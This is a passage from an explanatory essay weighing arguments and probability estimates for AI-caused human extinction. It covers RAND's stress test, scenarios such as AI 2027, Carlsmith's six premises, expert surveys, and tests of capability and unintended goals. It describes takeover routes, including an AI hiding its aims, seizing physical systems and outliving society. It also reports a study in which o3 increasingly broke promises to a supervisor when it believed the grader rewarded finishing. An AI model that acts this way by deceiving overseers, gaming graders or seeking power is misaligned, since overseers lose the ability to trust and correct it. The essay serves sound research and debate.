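The team then tried to prove itself wrong by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. It found that some people would probably survive even a nuclear war that used every existing warhead. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Still, the team judged engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, though the AI's main difficulty would be killing people in communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, but the team thought a deliberate effort to make the planet uninhabitable could. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

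The team also identified four things an AI would have to do, whichever threat it used: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. This is more useful to a forecaster than the finding about nuclear war, because defenders can try to prevent each one.

An AI's need to keep operating without people recurs in work by writers who disagree about much else. Richards and colleagues make a fully automated economy the condition for an AI to turn on us. The AI systems in *AI 2027* wait until they are sure they can survive without people. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an AI that decides to kill, the machines quietly build a self-contained economy before they attack the remaining humans. Keeping AI systems dependent on human labour would therefore obstruct many routes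 to catastrophe. It wouldn't stop people who used AI to kill, or a system that didn't care whether it survived.

RAND counted only complete extinction, but a permanent loss of control over the future would also be an existential catastrophe, almost regardless of how many people survived. One reply under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a forum post that answers the report, argues that losing control comes first. An AI that already ruled a population could order some people to act against others, and could take as long as it wanted. The isolated communities that saved humanity in RAND's disease scenario would then only delay extinction. RAND includes control of physical systems among its four requirements, but the reply treats control as the event that makes the other obstacles much easier to overcome.

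### Illustration or forecast?

Scenario writers have different aims, and a fair criticism of one can miss another completely.

| Work | Purpose | Method | Main finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Make abstract arguments vivid | One fictional AI, followed to the end | An AI with many options needs only one to work | Illustration |
| *AI 2027* | Give people a concrete future to dispute | Dated story with numerical forecasts and two endings | A good ending was hard to write without luck | Forecast in outline, illustration in detail |
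| Critch and Tsimerman | Answer "But how?" | Classification by who intends to kill | Five categories cover every case | Illustration |
| RAND's report | Find out whether AI could cause extinction | Stress test of three threats | Very hard but not impossible | Test of possibility, with no probability |

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about Sable, an AI that kills humanity with an engineered disease. The Spectator's review of the book, *The end is nigh*, calls the argument around the story urgent but "not well developed". Yudkowsky and Soares say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and they don't claim that events will definitely move so fast. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a 40-minute video version dropped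 some plot points for simplicity and changed others to make Sable more like current AI systems. If the plot is this easy to change, a hole in it does little damage to the argument, and finding it gripping gives a reader no extra evidence.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also makes a general claim. Its online supplement says, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that extinction is "the most likely outcome" if we rush into building AI smarter than humans. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. These are conditional forecasts, so they need evidence that a story can't provide. Lawfare's review of the book says it leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

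Critch and Tsimerman sort catastrophes into five categories by who intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes in the first that matches. In their example where nobody intends to kill, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve. In their example involving states, automated border defences escalate into a world war. In three of the five categories, the intention to kill is human, so evidence that AI systems have harmless goals wouldn't rule those out.

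The classification is complete by definition, which doesn't show that any of its categories is likely. The stories are presented as possibilities to avoid, not as inevitable events. In one, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025. That didn't happen, but the missed date matters little because the story wasn't meant to predict when it would.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

Missed dates matter more for *AI 2027*, which a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over programming and then AI research in 2027, China steals the leading American model, and the company that built it finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety work. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. If the company races on, misaligned systems run almost everything by 2030 and kill nearly everyone. If it slows down, a few months of extra work are enough to prevent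 this.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On big questions such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. For example, they made themselves choose a specific goal for the AI systems, although Lifland recalls giving that goal only perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

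Choosing the most likely event at every point wouldn't have solved the problem. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, probably nothing will, but the chance of going five years without such an event is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. A story in which everything stays normal can therefore be improbable too.

The writers thought the race ending was more likely, and included the other ending partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took more than a few months' delay, but they couldn't make the politics seem realistic. That is some evidence that a long slowdown would be difficult, though it may also reflect the limits of what a few writers could imagine.

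Their dates have moved in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw a 50% chance of AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. It was 2027 when drafting of AI 2027 began in January 2024, 2028 when AI 2027 was published, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median went from 2031 at publication to 2035.

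Newspapers reported this as a bigger retreat than it was, because they compared the old most likely year with the new median. The two can differ even within a single forecast. Someone who gives 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year has 2027 as the most likely year and the end of 2029 as the median.

The forecast dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the team's own organisation, moved the dates slightly earlier still and estimated that AI progress had been 70–90% as fast as in the story.

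This check was possible because *AI 2027* is detailed, which also made it easy to attack. The team judged its early-2026 chapter on automated programming very accurate, and its mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects, more of a miss. So the criticism that such stories can fit any evidence doesn't apply to *AI 2027*'s account of AI progress. The ending is much harder to check, because AI could advance at the predicted pace and still have harmless goals.

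The same update also made the team's dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. To turn one of these dates into a forecast for the actual world, a reader also has to estimate how likely governments are to intervene.

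## How does an argument become a probability?

An argument becomes a probability when somebody estimates how likely its premises are. Joe Carlsmith (2021) does this with the argument for AI catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He splits the argument into six premises, gives each one a credence on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the credences.

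### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. These are his credences from April 2021, with the running product in the last column.

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
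|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
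| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, is Carlsmith's credence that misaligned AI systems will seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Neither figure includes catastrophes that people might cause with obedient AI.

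Carlsmith set all six credences by judgment rather than calculation. On premise 3, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and they will be watching for systems that pretend to be safe. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less serious than losing control of the world. But a world that had let AI systems do that much damage would already be in serious trouble. He put both premises at 40%, but another reader could accept all of these considerations and choose 20% or 80%.

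The next table shows what would happen to the final answer if a reader did that, leaving the other four premises alone.

| | Premise 5 at 20% | Premise 5 at 40% | Premise 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise 3 at 20%** | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| **Premise 3 at 40%** | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| **Premise 3 at 80%** | 5.1% | 10% | 21% |

Two disagreements that would seem ordinary in conversation change the estimate from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 5. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has settled premises 1 and 2 can set just those two to 100%, which raises the estimate to 9.9% without any new evidence about AI systems' goals.

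Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises and got probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He says his premises are too imprecise to bet on in a prediction market. He also suspects that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He worries that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already take it seriously.

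He gives numbers anyway, because readers would learn even less about what he believes from a phrase like "significant risk", and because numbers make disagreement more productive. The second reason is a good one, since two people who put the risk at 1% and 20% can compare their estimates for each premise. If they differ only on premises 3 and 5, they can stop arguing about the rest.

### Why multiplying can give too low an answer

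In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, but the mistake in the estimate was visible before the result. A candidate who gets through five stages has turned out to be stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

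Carlsmith knows about the problem, and his credences are meant to avoid it because each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But it is hard to really imagine those conditions. A reader judging premise 5 has to suppose that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and that the precautions people relied on have failed. A reader who has today's laws and institutions in mind instead will probably give too low a number.

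The number of premises can also distort the final probability. Many people hesitate to call any claim about the future more than 90% likely. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%, so a sceptic could lower the estimate just by splitting the same argument into more premises. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent, so the second result is not independent confirmation.

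Like the four steps of the basic argument, Carlsmith's premises don't cover every route to catastrophe. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives in premise 2 were weak. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds. They are lower bounds as long as the credences are right, but if 40% is too high for premise 3, the true probability could still be below 5%.

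These are reasons to multiply carefully, but they don't make multiplying wrong. Some events do require many things to happen, and people who guess the overall probability directly can easily forget that. Splitting up the argument at least forces them to look at each requirement.

### Why a list of disasters can give too high an answer

The opposite error comes from listing ways for things to go wrong and asking how likely each one is. Suppose that someone thinks of ten different ways in which AI could destroy humanity and can't bring themselves to put any of them below 5%. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one is

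1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If someone gives each of twenty independent stories of AI catastrophe a 5% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is 64%. A longer list of stories raises the estimate, just as a longer chain of premises lowers it. But the 5% may mean only "I can't rule this out", which is a poor basis for a calculation. The same person could write twenty stories in which AI turns out well, give each a 5% chance, and get a 64% chance of a good outcome. The two answers add up to 128%, so at least one must be wrong.

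A useful test is therefore to estimate the chance of survival separately and see whether the two figures add up to 100%. Carlsmith does something like this in an appendix by restating each premise as a reason to expect that things will be fine. This gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, though he again made the figures agree on purpose.

### Starting from the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, make survival the main question. They describe four ways in which humanity might come through:

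- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat these as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To estimate the risk, they ask how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a 20% chance, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

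Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in these stories. For the total risk to be below 1%, each layer would have to work about 68% of the time. For the last layer, that figure takes more confidence than it may seem to, because it means that people would probably catch every dangerous system in a world where the science has succeeded, no ban has held, and extremely powerful systems have goals that would lead them to destroy us.

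Cappelen and colleagues say their approach shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive and can't just call the disaster stories speculative. This is fair to a sceptic who is sure that nothing will go wrong, but less fair to one who doubts a particular probability estimate, since failing to describe a route to survival is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

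Most of Carlsmith's premises fail in exactly the situations that Cappelen and colleagues call survival stories, so a consistent person should get similar answers from both methods. The methods differ on futures that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith's product leaves these out of the risk, which in effect counts them as survival, while the layered model counts anything outside its four survival stories as destruction.

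The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in a published reply that the layered method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because the list of survival stories may be incomplete. One of his examples is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which those with good goals restrain those with bad ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are happy to add this as a fifth story, though they warn that the misaligned systems might be more capable if making a system safe also makes it weaker.

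They accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You think of the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate how likely each one is. You might have missed a reason, but if your friend doesn't come, it will probably be for one of those on your list. However, we know the usual reasons for missing a party from experience, and we have no such experience of a civilisation living through the arrival of superintelligence, so their list could be missing a great deal.

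Another critic, Rory Svarc, defends the alignment story by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals and want power, yet don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries are deterred by the damage that rivals of similar strength could do, and humans may be unable to deter a superintelligence this way. They add that they argued only that these difficulties make alignment less likely to succeed, not that it was hopeless.

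Carlsmith's figure and the layered figure are not lower and upper bounds on one number, because they measure different things. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, so a ban that held until 2100 would prevent Carlsmith's catastrophe but might not prevent theirs. But they count it as survival if AI systems hold political control and leave people free in their personal lives, whereas Carlsmith would probably regard that as a permanent loss of power.

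### Do such numbers have any basis?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to support a probability and argue that the first two are unavailable for AI existential risk.

The first way to get a probability is to count past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequency to be a guide. No such set exists for extinction by AI. Extinctions of other animals caused by humans and the effects of earlier inventions on people are both possible substitutes, but they would give very different answers, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

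The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do when they work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has such a theory for very capable AI systems.

That leaves subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that putting a number on it makes it look more solid than it is. Pinker makes the same complaint with the phrase "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith's report is systematic, but the objection still applies because its estimate is the product of six subjective judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters' success on everyday questions shows any skill at predicting AI catastrophe.

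Alexander had defended such numbers a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). A fair coin has a 50% probability of landing heads. If you know that a coin is biased but have no idea which way, you should still say 50% for the first toss, although you know much less about this coin. Alexander concludes that a probability doesn't have to reflect how much knowledge it is based on.

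The coin example shows that a probability can make sense without a frequency to support it, but not that anyone else should adopt a particular person's probability. Two people who know equally little about the biased coin will both say 50%, but people who have thought about AI for years give very different probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of catastrophe from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A minister can't use them all, and has no record of past extinctions from which to tell whose judgement is best.

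A stronger reply is that nobody can avoid judging the risk. A government that does nothing about it is acting as though the risk were small or prevention too expensive, whether or not it writes down a number. Carlsmith says that our actions will often express "bets" about the future even if we never make a forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that no objective probability is available, but still regards experts' estimates as important information for policy.

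Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these figures don't deserve the trust people give an insurer's, and that a government needs better grounds for a costly law than one expert's estimate of 20%. But their argument, like Deutsch's objection to such forecasts, counts against LeCun's 0.01% as much as against Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

### What researchers say when asked

The largest collections of estimates come from the surveys of AI researchers that Grace has led for AI Impacts. In 2023 researchers were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high numbers, which pulled the mean well above the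 median.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four wordings, one of which produced a median of 10% while the others produced 5%. The 10% came from a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, so its higher median suggests that small changes in wording affected the answers. Different people answered the different versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves.

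This complicates comparisons with the 2024 survey, which are sound only between identically worded questions. More than half of the 1,580 researchers in that survey gave at least 10%, so the median was at least 10%. This is an apparent doubling in a year, but the control question already had a median of 10% in 2023. The 2024 answers are also two years old, and Alexander expects researchers would give higher ones now. He reports that 72% of those surveyed wanted more priority for AI safety research, a result that doesn't depend on their ability to estimate small probabilities.

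*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers to such surveys depend on how the questions are framed, and that the people who answer may not be typical. In 2023, for example, researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

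The audience at a public event at Harvard University, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, is an extreme example of selection. Before the event started, the audience gave an average estimate of 50.5% on a similar question, about three times the researchers' average. People who believe that AI may destroy humanity are presumably more likely to attend such an event.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. This may be true, but researchers can't survey people's views on extinction without mentioning it, and respondents were free to answer zero.

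*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little contact with the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them are also the least worried. Learning the arguments about AI risk may convince people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

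### What each estimate is a probability of

Even one person's estimates can vary a lot with the definition of disaster. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, published several in *My views on "doom"* (2023). He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46%, next to other people's estimates of different events.

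Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that in September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. In November he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He gave no number, and listeners might reasonably take "high" to mean anything from 10% to 80%.

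By contrast, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The new figure is for a scenario in which alignment research makes no further progress, so it should be lower if the research continues to succeed.

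The table lists these alongside other recent estimates. The estimates by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, also come from Transformer. The estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Source of estimate | Estimate | Event | Deadline or assumption |
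|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | At least 10%, from over half of respondents | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No deadline |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | 5–8% | Human extinction caused by AI | No further progress on alignment |
| Greenblatt | 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | International coordination and heavy investment in safety |
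| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No deadline |
| Nanda, September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | No deadline |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Within three years |

Greenblatt's 7% is the risk that would remain if the world made a serious effort, while Dalrymple's 5–8% is the risk if alignment made no more progress. So although the numbers are almost the same, Greenblatt is much more worried than Dalrymple about a world that doesn't try hard.

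The period a probability covers matters just as much. Carlsmith's revised figure covered 48 years, and a 10% chance spread evenly over that period is about 0.2% a year. Hubinger's minimum estimate was a 10% chance within a decade, or about 1% a year, and it counted only the death of all humans.

The recent statements by Dalrymple and Christiano suggest very different views of how things are going, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI could take over and leave people alive. Dalrymple became more optimistic partly because current models are better aligned than he had expected, and because he thinks aligned models can help monitor stronger ones. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, cautions in the same article that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since today's models aren't really superhuman yet. The reliability of Dalrymple's new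 estimate depends on whether the good behaviour he has seen would continue in systems much more capable than the people overseeing them.

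## What evidence could test the argument before a catastrophe?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no evidence could test the argument before a catastrophe, and that this disqualifies it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down his reasoning premise by premise, filling in steps he left unstated.

Andreessen says that arguments for AI catastrophe have no testable hypothesis or predictive model, which makes them religious speculation and not science. He also says they are contradictory, because they depend on a machine that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or blind rule-following can send it off course. This second charge is weaker, because a system can be good at reaching a bad goal. For example, it could be superb at increasing a number that its developers chose badly.

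Koçak and colleagues compare Andreessen's reasoning with what Yudkowsky said on the same podcast to find where the two conflict, without judging whether either charge is sound. They conflict over whether the argument has any testable content, among other points. Yudkowsky thinks the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past its security, and researchers can test whether a system can do either. He then says that such a system could improve itself, unobserved, until it could kill everyone, which nobody can safely test. Andreessen is therefore wrong that the early parts of Yudkowsky's reasoning are untestable, but he has a point about the end of it.

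### Dangerous to test, or empty?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The claim that a full-scale nuclear war would darken the sky and starve most of humanity is falsifiable, but nobody should start such a war to test it. Scientists can still check parts of the claim, for example by measuring how high smoke from large forest fires rises.

Other claims predict nothing. Suppose someone says that an AI system's bad behaviour proves it is dangerous, and that good behaviour proves it is hiding its intentions. No behaviour could then count against the claim. Probability theory rules out reasoning like this. If H is the hypothesis and E is a possible test result, then

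P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The credence before a test is the average of the credences after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result would raise the credence, another has to lower it.

Concealment can still make a test less informative. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 40% chance that a training method gives models an unwanted goal. Her test detects the goal in 70% of models that have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of models that don't. A positive result should raise her credence to

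0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 82%

and a negative result should lower it to 18%. If models with the goal can recognise the test and hide, the detection rate might fall to 12%. A negative result then leaves her at 39%, almost where she started, but a positive one takes her only to 44%. It is reasonable to distrust good behaviour on a test that models can fake, as long as one accepts that the test is poor evidence in both directions.

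All this applies to forecasts. A reasoning exercise, like a proof in geometry, needs only to be free of mistakes.

Evidence could probably shift most of the dispute about AI catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from one podcast and traced each disagreement to the premises behind it. About two-thirds of these underlying disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and 11% concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. The podcast's guests may not be typical, and evidence that could settle a dispute in principle may be hard to get. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months and produced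 little agreement.

### Could theory replace the experiment?

If nobody can safely test the whole argument, a mathematical model might provide the answer. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what such a model would have to contain.

The paper starts from Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It studies an extreme version, which it calls Extinction-level Goodhart's Law: the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. Because the hypothesis is conditional, someone can accept it and still think that no real system will ever pursue a goal that far.

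They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointed straight at the Moon, which will move before the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob decide to test this with a model. An accurate model might need calculus, which perhaps nobody in their world has invented. A rough one could be enough, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the flight time, because Bob's argument depends on all three. A model with a stationary Moon can't test his argument, however precise it is. Even a model with all three features might fail, for instance because it leaves out the Moon's width.

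Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for an argument in favour of their hypothesis. The first column below lists its four premises. Each premise requires the model to have a feature that many familiar games and simulations lack.

| Premise | What the model must include | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Ideas such as "human" and "harm" that are not simply built in as labels | A game with one action called "help" and another called "harm" |
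| A system with a faulty goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings | A world in which the system can change or dismantle almost anything | An online meeting space full of objects that do nothing |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions would fail by default against a powerful enough system | Restrictions that can fail | A model of the Earth built in the video game Minecraft |

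They add two general conditions. First, the model's builders must at least try to make it reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. Second, for anyone to prove anything with the model, a team of outstanding experts must be able to find the system's best strategies and show that they are the best.

The real world meets all of these conditions except the last, because nobody can calculate the best strategy for it. Some kinds of poker meet the last condition but can't represent extinction. Every feature that makes a model relevant also makes it harder to solve, so a model with all of them may be too complex to solve. The alternative is to gather evidence by building increasingly powerful AI systems, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might not be able to detect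 the danger even if it is real.

They say "might" because they haven't proved that every adequate model is unsolvable. The Los Alamos physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere without an experiment because a fairly simple calculation included everything that mattered. Somebody may find a similarly simple calculation for AI. Until then, the result is as much a problem for sceptics as for people who worry about AI. A simulation in which an AI system never harms anyone is not evidence of safety if the simulation can't represent serious harm.

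Their paper also suggests dividing the question into smaller problems and studying each with a manageable model. Researchers have been doing something similar with experiments that test single premises on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### Testing capability

The first step of the basic argument, that developers will build systems far more capable than people, is the easiest to check along the way. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this by measuring how long a task a system can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's success from that time. In simplified form, the curve is

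P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steep the curve is, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This has the same shape as the Elo formula, with tasks in place of opponents. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 90% of three-hour tasks but only a third of 54-hour ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's results from November. Time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

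These results strongly support continued rapid progress towards step 1. The test could have gone the other way, since a plateau would have shown up as a flat line. The results don't establish how far the progress extends to work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at such tasks too, but a system that was still poor at them might struggle to plan anything new in the outside world.

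The measurements also become less certain as tasks get longer. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its earlier set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Even a long time horizon is not evidence about a system's goals.

### Testing for goals that nobody intended

Step 3 is the claim that some of the systems' goals will conflict with ours. This could happen, for example, if training leaves a system with a goal its developers didn't intend.

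In much of today's reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it might instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. This is called reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is following its grader. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while the company's leaders prefer double ones, and the other learned the opposite. Neither style is better, so if each copy uses the style it learned the grader prefers, the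 model is following the grader. The researchers taught the grader's preference through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and behave accordingly.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or a company's leaders. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leaders, the results changed much less across versions.

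Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

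Changing what the model believed about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training. If the researchers had tested only the situation in the last column, they would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The late version kept its promises when it thought the grader wanted that and usually broke them when it thought otherwise.

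This supports the claim that training can produce a goal developers didn't intend, and that more training can strengthen it. It also partly answers Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's complaint that the theory behind the worry makes no testable predictions about existing systems. Carlsmith and others had argued years earlier that reinforcement learning might produce reward-seekers, and the experiment could have shown that it didn't.

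In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 study with Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always creates reward-seekers.

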